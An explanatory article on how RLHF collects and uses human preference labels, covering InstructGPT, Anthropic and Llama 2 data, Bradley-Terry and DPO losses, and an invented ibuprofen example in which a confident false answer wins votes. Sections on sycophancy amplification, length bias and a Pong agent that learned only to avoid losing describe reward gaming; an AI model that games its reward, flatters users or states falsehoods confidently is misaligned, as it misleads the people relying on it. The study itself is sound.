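# Preference labeling in RLHF: comparing answers, rewriting weak ones and marking fluent falsehoods

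## How human judgments enter the training of a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have used it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The judgments come from annotators, people a developer pays or asks to assess the model's work. An annotator sees a prompt (what the user wrote) and one or more responses (what the model answered). The annotator may be asked to choose the better of two responses, rewrite a weak one, or mark the false statements in one that reads well.

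### Why a pretrained model needs feedback

Every chat model starts as a pretrained language model. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This gives it a broad command of what people write but does not make it useful to users.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a model called InstructGPT, illustrates this gap. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the pretrained model GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, such as to explain the theory of gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This output is a reasonable prediction, since a request like that could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

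Most pipelines still begin by having people write good responses and training the model to imitate them. This helps a good deal, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why it falls short. Imitation training raises the probability of whatever tokens the human writer used, without distinguishing an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also pulls the model toward every example, including the sloppy ones. Finally, the model continues text that people wrote during training but continues its own text in use, and this mismatch can degrade quality.

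In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert argues that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is plausible for a poem or a summary, but less obviously true for a question of fact, where the judge may need the same knowledge as the writer.

### From robot clips to chat models

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts toward those that earn a high reward, so somebody has to write a rule that computes the reward. It is unclear what that rule would be for a backflip. The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and asked which they preferred. People could also answer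 that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and the researchers discarded the pairs people could not compare. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated hopping robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

Two findings from that work carried over to chat models. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and they had to keep supplying comparisons as the program's behavior changed. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, because the reward network had captured only part of the goal. This led to extremely long rallies.

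Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained models to produce the kind of summary that annotators chose. Annotators preferred the output of one of these models, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

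Summarizing is one task with a fairly clear standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the same recipe to general assistants, using whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including requests for stories, brainstorming, questions and chat. Annotators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were the default on its paid service, and chat products from several companies followed.

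### The pipeline, step by step

OpenAI documented InstructGPT unusually well in 2022. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern practice, so this account, though old, is still a good source on the parts of the process.

The work begins with demonstrations, which are human-written responses for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. They trained the model on human-written responses to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but from a much smaller and deliberately assembled collection of text. The resulting model usually attempts the task, and the later stages of training build on it.

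Next, the fine-tuned model answers each new prompt several times. A language model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so one prompt can yield different responses. Annotators then judge the responses. In a pairwise comparison, they see two and pick the better one. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at once, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. This stage covered about 33,000 prompts.

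During the rest of training, the model will produce many more responses than 40 people could read, so the developers train a reward model to stand in for the annotators. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the network to output a score instead. Training pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the other, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference.

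The last stage trains the chat model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. It needs prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) but no new human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. (A later method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.)

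If the score were all that counted, the policy would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the policy gives the response, π^SFT is the probability the supervised fine-tuned model gives it, and β sets how much the difference counts. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, so the term is usually called the KL penalty.

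For example, suppose β is 0.1 and one response scores 2.0, but the policy is now 20 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the full reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A second response scores only 1.9 but is exactly as likely as it was at the start, so nothing is subtracted and its full reward is higher.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse into a single way of answering, and to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. They also tested weak penalties. Annotators liked the summaries better after light optimization, but with more optimization their preferences fell behind the reward model's predictions. Eventually, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

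Developers can then repeat the process, collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. However, most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

OpenAI reported that this training used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, the human labels do more to select among things the model could already have written than to teach it facts.

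### Two answers about ibuprofen

In an invented example, a user writes, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Is it safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back?" The model produces two responses.

Response A reads: "Good news! There is no known interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril, so you can take them together with confidence. Lisinopril relaxes your blood vessels, while ibuprofen reduces inflammation, so the two work in completely different ways. Take ibuprofen with food to protect your stomach, and follow the dose on the packet. I hope your back feels better soon."

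Response B reads: "Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure and can harm the kidneys."

Response A is wrong on the point that matters. Ibuprofen is an NSAID (a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug), according to the first line of the *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* from FDA, the US drug regulator. The label for Zestril, a brand of lisinopril, on file at FDA (2014), lists NSAIDs among the drug interactions. DrugCentral, an online drug database, reproduces the full drug interactions section of a lisinopril label. According to that section, NSAIDs may reduce the drug's effect on blood pressure, and in patients who are elderly, short of fluid (including those on diuretics) or already have poor kidney function, the combination may worsen kidney function, possibly causing acute kidney failure. The damage is usually reversible, and the label recommends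 periodic monitoring. Response B is therefore right, though it leaves out who is most at risk.

The false sentence in response A is a fluent falsehood, meaning that it is written so clearly and confidently that it reads as true. Much of the text around it is accurate. The two drugs do work in different ways, and taking ibuprofen with food is ordinary advice, so a reader who checks those parts may trust the rest.

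### What kind of label a preference is

Much of machine learning relies on labels such as "this picture shows a cat". That label describes only the picture, so its truth doesn't depend on what other pictures are shown beside it, or on who asked or why. If two people disagree about it, one of them has probably made a mistake.

A preference label depends on both the prompt and the responses being compared. If the user had asked only how the two drugs work, response A would have been more useful than response B. Response B might also beat A but lose to a third response that gives the same warning in friendlier words. Because the reward model learns from these comparisons, its training fixes only the differences between scores, and adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by hand, which they did by shifting the scores so that the human-written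 demonstrations averaged zero.

The label also depends on who is judging. A pharmacist would pick B at once, but somebody with no medical knowledge and a queue of other items could reasonably pick A. The InstructGPT annotators, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, were judging answers to other people's questions and had to guess what the asker had wanted. Their instructions mattered too. When criteria conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same two responses could thus earn opposite labels at different stages of one project. The researchers acknowledged that their model was fitted to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves.

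Lambert describes preferences as something developers use when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about a goldfish. For mathematics or code, developers can often check a response automatically and reward the model for passing. The ibuprofen question has a right answer, but no simple program can check it, so an annotator judges it along with tone and length, which are matters of taste.

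The record an annotator produces depends on the task. A pairwise comparison records the prompt, both responses and the winner. An annotator who knows about the interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril will choose B, and one who doesn't will probably choose A, but the record won't include the reason in either case. In a rewrite, the annotator might take response A, replace its false claim with the warning about blood pressure and kidneys, remove the reassurance that depended on that claim, and keep the friendly tone and the advice about food. The record then contains the original and corrected responses, which differ mainly in the error. A flag marks something in a response as false or otherwise faulty. Here the annotator would attach it to the span of text "There is no known interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril". This record locates the error exactly, but it doesn't include a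 correction or show whether A or B is better overall.

Comparisons and rewrites both work with the reward model described above because each supplies a pair of answers with one preferred, which a mark on nine words doesn't do. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators record whether a response contained a hallucination, meaning made-up information, and used those marks to measure their models. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, the hallucination rate was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. But the formula they used to train the reward model could take only comparisons as input.

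## Choosing the better of two answers

Before an annotator compares two responses, the developer decides whose question to use, which models answer it, what "better" means and whether the annotator may call a tie. These decisions shape the labels, which are all the reward model has to learn from.

### Where the prompts and responses come from

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who were trying out early versions of the model on a web page called the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user. Annotators wrote the prompts for the first models because customers rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3. When annotators later sorted the customers' prompts by type, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing such as a story, 11.2% asked for brainstorming, and 12.4% were open questions, the type that would include the ibuprofen question.

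Anthropic and Meta had annotators write the prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes annotators holding whole conversations with Anthropic's models and choosing between two responses at every turn. Annotators who wrote the question know what it meant, whereas OpenAI's annotators had to guess what a prompt meant. But people who make up questions for pay don't need the answers and won't act on them.

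The two responses must differ enough to be worth comparing. A setting called temperature controls how often a model strays from the most likely next token, and two responses generated at a low temperature may be nearly identical. For its Llama 2 chat model, Meta took the two responses from different variants of the model and also varied the temperature, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Anthropic used one model for some pairs and two for others. For part of its data, it had a model write several responses, usually 16, and used an earlier reward model to select which ones annotators saw. This raised the quality of the responses being compared, but if the earlier reward model wrongly gave a good response a low score, annotators were unlikely to see it and correct the mistake.

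### What counts as better

Labeling guidelines range in length from a sentence to many pages. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defines "helpful" as whichever answer the annotator personally finds more useful. Annotators should watch for responses that break off halfway or only promise to do the task. If they don't know the topic, they should do some light research or skip the item. An annotator could settle the ibuprofen question by checking a drug label for a few minutes, but one who believes response A has no reason to look.

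Lambert's annotators answered on a slider from 1 (response A is much better) to 8 (response B is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie has to choose 4 or 5. Meta's annotators picked a winner and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", which also makes eight possible answers. An annotator would use that last label both when two poems seem equally good and when they can't tell which piece of medical advice is true.

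OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark ties between responses of similar quality, but dropped the ties when training the reward model. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the annotator expressed a preference stronger than the weakest available. Both practices remove noisy labels but also discard evidence that two responses deserve similar scores. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) attempts to use ties instead.

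Forced choices work worst when both responses are bad. In *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an annotator who must pick between two hallucinated responses, so the reward model trains on noise. The chosen response gets the same credit as a response chosen over a good one.

A developer can also ask annotators to give a written reason for each choice, as OpenAI reportedly does in its current Project Lily. The reason would show whether the person who chose response B had noticed the drug interaction or just liked short answers. But the standard training formula doesn't use written reasons, so somebody has to read them or turn them into another kind of label.

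### Ranking more than two responses

A ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K*−1)/2 pairs, so OpenAI got as many as 36 from one prompt by having nine responses ranked. Pairs from the same ranking aren't independent evidence. If an annotator ranks nine responses about ibuprofen and puts the false one on top, that one mistake makes it the preferred response in eight pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a response from a ranking of *K* could be used in *K*−1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the particular examples instead of general patterns. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, which also reduced computation because the network had to process each response only once.

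Ranking answers consistently may be harder than picking the best one. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators at Google judge sets of five summaries. When the annotators chose only the best summary, their average kappa was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked in a new interface, kappa for the best summary fell to 0.46. However, the researchers changed the task and the interface at the same time, and the annotators had six months' practice with the old interface. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations in the new interface, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

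### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model connects the choices to scores. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, ≻ means "preferred to", and *r*θ(*x*,*y*) is the score that the reward model gives response *y*. θ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a value close to 1.

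Suppose the reward model scores response B, with the correct warning, at 1.2 and response A at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that annotators will choose B 69% of the time.

Training compares such predictions with what annotators chose. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one pair

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

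where *P* is the probability from the formula above, *y*w is the response the annotator preferred (the winner), *y*l is the other one (the loser) and log is the natural logarithm. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator chose A, the model had given that outcome a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training averages the loss over the whole collection of comparisons. For rankings, Ouyang and colleagues also divided by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine wouldn't outweigh a ranking of four.

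Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the answer the annotator chose relative to the other answer's score. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other answer. That probability is 0.31 if the annotator picks B, which the model rated more likely, and 0.69 if the annotator picks A. Labels the model rated unlikely therefore change the scores most, whether the model or the annotator was wrong.

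### When most annotators are wrong

Now suppose ten annotators judge the ibuprofen pair, and seven prefer the false response A. If the reward model fits this pair alone, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so that σ(Δ) = 0.7, where Δ is A's lead in score. Solving for Δ gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The false answer ends up 0.85 ahead. More annotators of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. To reverse the ranking, the developer needs to use different annotators or better inform the current ones. If nine in ten knew about the interaction and chose B, B would lead by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2.

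The size of the gap depends on how people split, not on how much the difference matters. A seven-to-three vote produces a gap of 0.85 whether it is over a dangerous medical claim or two poems.

A real dataset would seldom show this split. To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. With one annotator from this pool, there would be a 70% chance that the record showed only A beating B. For a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores becomes. Other comparisons limit the gap because they affect the same network weights, and ending training early limits it too. The reward model can still learn a 70% preference from many similar pairs if annotators chose the confident answer in about 70% of them.

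Bai and colleagues checked whether reward models get these proportions right. They took pairs of responses the model hadn't trained on, grouped them by difference in score, and compared how often annotators chose the higher-scoring response with the Bradley-Terry prediction. A model trained only on helpfulness data matched the prediction very well, while one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. This is good evidence that the scores predict annotators' choices, at least on responses like those in the training data, but it doesn't show whether those choices were correct.

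The formula also assumes that all responses can be ranked on a single scale. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 0.8, so A scores 1.6 higher than C and, under the formula, must beat it 83% of the time. But people who judge one pair on accuracy and another on tone can easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

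### Why scores from different prompts don't compare

Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss. The constant can differ between prompts. For example, adding 5 to the score of every response about ibuprofen and subtracting 3 from the score of every poem about a goldfish would leave the differences within each prompt the same. In symbols, *r*(*x*,*y*) and *r*(*x*,*y*) + *c*(*x*) fit the data equally well for any choice of *c*(*x*).

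A poem with a score of 2 isn't necessarily better than medical advice with a score of 1. The scores can still train a policy, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the prompt it has received.

In practice, scores may be more comparable across prompts than the math guarantees, because one network computes them all. Meta's researchers asked annotators to rate single responses from 1 to 7 and found that the reward models' scores tracked those ratings well overall. They took this as grounds for using the score to judge a response by itself, though training on comparisons doesn't guarantee that this works.

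### DPO: the same comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the reward with a KL penalty described earlier. For any scoring function *r*, the policy that earns the highest average reward after the penalty is

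$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model πref is the starting point, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy π* takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of those products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are far too many possible responses. But solving the equation for the score gives

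$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, just as *c*(*x*) did. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training πθ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

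The weights θ now belong to the policy, and 𝔼 means the average over *D*, the collection of comparisons. In effect, a response's score is how much more likely the policy has become to write it than the reference model was. If β = 0.1 and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the gap between their scores is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.14. The implied probability is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63, so training would keep widening the gap.

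The seven-to-three vote for the false ibuprofen answer, A, corresponds to a gap of 0.85. To fit that gap with β at 0.1, the policy has to raise the odds of writing A instead of B by a factor of *e*^8.5, or nearly 5,000. The change to each token can be small. If A were 100 tokens long, making each token about 9% likelier would be enough. But a modest majority among annotators still becomes a strong tendency in the model. The first equation above gives the same factor for a policy trained to the optimum with a separate reward model.

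*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported that it did as well as or better than existing RLHF methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. Zhao notes that because the method has no separate reward model to inspect, it is harder to find out what biases the policy has picked up from annotators.

### InstructGPT: two sets of priorities

For each prompt, OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT first gave every response an overall grade from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses on a separate page. They were generally supposed to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge.

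Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, although they described these as "what we really care about". They reasoned that putting them first in training would mean teaching the model to refuse some requests, and a model that learned this too broadly might refuse harmless ones. They also thought the right level of caution would depend on the application.

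The final instructions required annotators, in most cases, to prefer the more truthful and harmless response over the more helpful one. Annotators could choose the more helpful response only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, or medical or legal advice. Under that rule, an annotator who spots the error in the ibuprofen example has to choose response B. The same annotator could argue under the training instructions that A answers more fully and kindly, though it's hard to see how false reassurance about a drug helps anybody.

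Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved.

OpenAI also tested how much the reward model depended on particular annotators by splitting them into five groups and training on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. So the model mostly learned preferences that the groups shared. But OpenAI had screened the annotators who supplied the training data, and five groups drawn from them could easily share blind spots.

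### Anthropic's 2022 data: annotators define "helpful"

Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked collection. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers chose which annotators to keep by reading how well they wrote to the model, not by checking the quality of their labels, because they expected people who held interesting conversations to judge well too. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators', they agreed only about 63% of the time.

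In conversations for collecting helpfulness data, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response at each turn, and the chat continued from that response. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The first two rounds produced about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. A later round, using models that Anthropic updated about once a week, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Annotators also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

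Annotators checked facts less strictly than their instructions required. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in a page of expanded instructions, asked them to fact-check specific claims and never reward a false one. It warned them that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics, and gave the example of a response about introducing a new dog to a cat, which contained bad advice and an invented statistic about 70% of pet owners. Yet the researchers did not expect much checking, and they noticed that annotators often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Clicking a link takes seconds, so the annotators probably didn't regularly look up claims that would have taken minutes to check.

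Pay may have contributed, since most of the comparisons came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task and so, as Bai and colleagues note, had an incentive to finish conversations quickly.

The resulting reward model made a few similar, confident mistakes on a separate set of test pairs. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a detailed explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270. (There are 538, and 270 is a majority.) The researchers counted the honest response as better, but the model scored the explanation much higher. Anthropic's staff wrote both responses, and the reward model was trained only on text from models, so this example may exaggerate how prone the model is to this mistake on ordinary responses.

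### Llama 2: recording how much better

Meta collected far more data, about 1.4 million comparisons over 14 weekly batches. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. The researchers left out safety comparisons in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one.

Where Anthropic discarded the strength of a preference, Meta built it into the loss for the reward model:

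$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin *m* is a fixed number for each of the four ratings, largest for "significantly better". With the margin, the loss is small only if the winner's score leads by more than *m*. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a margin of 1, the loss is −log σ(−0.2), which is 0.80 instead of the 0.37 it would be without the margin, so training pushes the scores further apart.

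Meta tested two sets of margins for the helpfulness model. Accuracy in the table is how often the reward model scored the annotators' chosen response higher.

| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
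| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, half a percentage point overall at best. Accuracy depends much more on how sure the annotators were. The reward model was right about four times in five when they saw a clear winner, but did little better than chance when they were unsure. Annotators were also unsure more often as the project went on, because better models produced pairs of responses that were harder to tell apart.

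The margin also pushed the scores toward two extremes, which the researchers said could be a problem for algorithms such as PPO that are sensitive to the distribution of rewards. The scores also no longer translate directly into probabilities. If all ten annotators in the seven-to-three vote had called their choice "significantly better", fitting the loss with the small margin would put A ahead by 1.43 instead of 0.85. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert that lead to 81% support for A, when the true figure was 70%.

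For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found "diminishing improvements after data scaling". The margin may have become less useful because a reward model trained on many similar pairs can learn from the votes alone which differences are large. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) is a later attempt to set margins adaptively. Meta also began having annotators edit the winning response for some Llama 3 prompts, which gave the model a third, better response to learn from.

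### Project Lily: four responses and a score

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by 404 Media on September 14, 2026, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. The prompts come from users, as most did for InstructGPT, so annotators again have to work out what someone else wanted.

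Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site that covered the investigation, describes the task in more detail. The annotator reads an anonymized prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user, and writes one sentence on what the user wants. The annotator then compares four responses and notes at least three points that match or fall short of the behavior OpenAI wants. The annotator scores each response from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. Annotators should pay extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers without sources.

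Most of the reported criteria concern tone and style. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, annotators judge whether a response answers the question and whether it overuses emojis, flattery, a patronizing tone or stock AI phrases. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not that it knows what an experience is like. Annotators flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy. One annotator said the work pays more than $50 an hour. The same person said the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

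In the ibuprofen example, suppose the annotator's summary reads, "The user wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure medicine." Responses A and B are the same as before. Response C gives the right warning but adds, "I know what back pain is like." Response D also gives the right warning but scolds the user like a child. If the annotator doesn't know about the drug interaction, they might note that A is direct and friendly but lacks a source, and that C claims an experience an AI can't have. They might score B 6, A 5, and C and D 3 each.

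An annotator who thought all four responses were poor could give each one a 2, but a plain ranking can't record that judgment. If OpenAI converted these scores into pairs, as it did with InstructGPT's rankings, it would lose that information. Four responses would yield six pairs, or five after dropping the tie between C and D. In two of those five, the false answer would rank above a true one.

The rule about unsourced medical answers might prevent this, since A cites nothing and an annotator who looked for a source could discover the interaction. But an annotator could check that a source is present without reading it, so a version of A with an official-looking link might pass. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably evaluates accuracy separately. If so, that team's labels would have to outweigh the good marks A earned here for its manner.

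## What a reward model learns from comparisons besides quality

In the ibuprofen pair, response A is about three times as long as B, opens with "Good news!" and tells the user what they probably hoped to hear. If the annotator picks A, the label doesn't include the reason, so training can raise the score for any feature that distinguishes A from B, including length and cheerfulness. One such label has little effect, but if annotators pick the longer response slightly more often across thousands of comparisons, scoring longer responses higher reduces the loss. The reward model then learns to favor length, even if nobody wanted longer responses.

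### How a small preference grows

Training the policy can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a behavior spreads when a policy is trained on a given set of scores. Their formula covers any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let *p* be the starting model's probability of writing a response with the feature. For the policy that earns the highest average reward after the KL penalty, that probability changes by

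$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0$$

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's responses that have the feature, *m*₀ is the same average over those that lack it, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose annotators choose the response with a list 55% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the list then adds about 0.2 to the reward. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, optimizing that reward would multiply the odds of using a list by *e*² (about 7.4). A model that used lists in 20% of its responses would end up using them in 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7%, because the same factor would multiply much smaller odds.

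Because these are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose nine in ten responses with lists score 0.2 below responses without lists, and one in ten scores 0.8 above. Responses with lists then score lower on average, yet the best policy would use lists nearly 99% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, so these figures show the direction of the change better than its size.

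### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT has human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD has pairs in which a model was prompted to write one good response and one bad one.

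To separate the effect of length from that of other features, one study sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each band. It also ran PPO without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. Language models standing in for annotators then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's.

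| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer response won in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

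On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in score came from longer responses. On Stack, responses were already near the length limit before PPO, so there was less room to raise the score by making them longer.

The win rates are weaker evidence, since the judges may also have favored long responses. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. For WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer responses than the length-only policy (an average of 141 tokens versus 118), yet its win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its responses with repetition and led it to write more descriptive ones.

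Annotators preferred the longer answer in 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the scores of a reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Researchers tracked individual comparisons during training and found a likely reason. The model gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs the model got confidently wrong. Length may have been easier to learn than whatever else annotators cared about.

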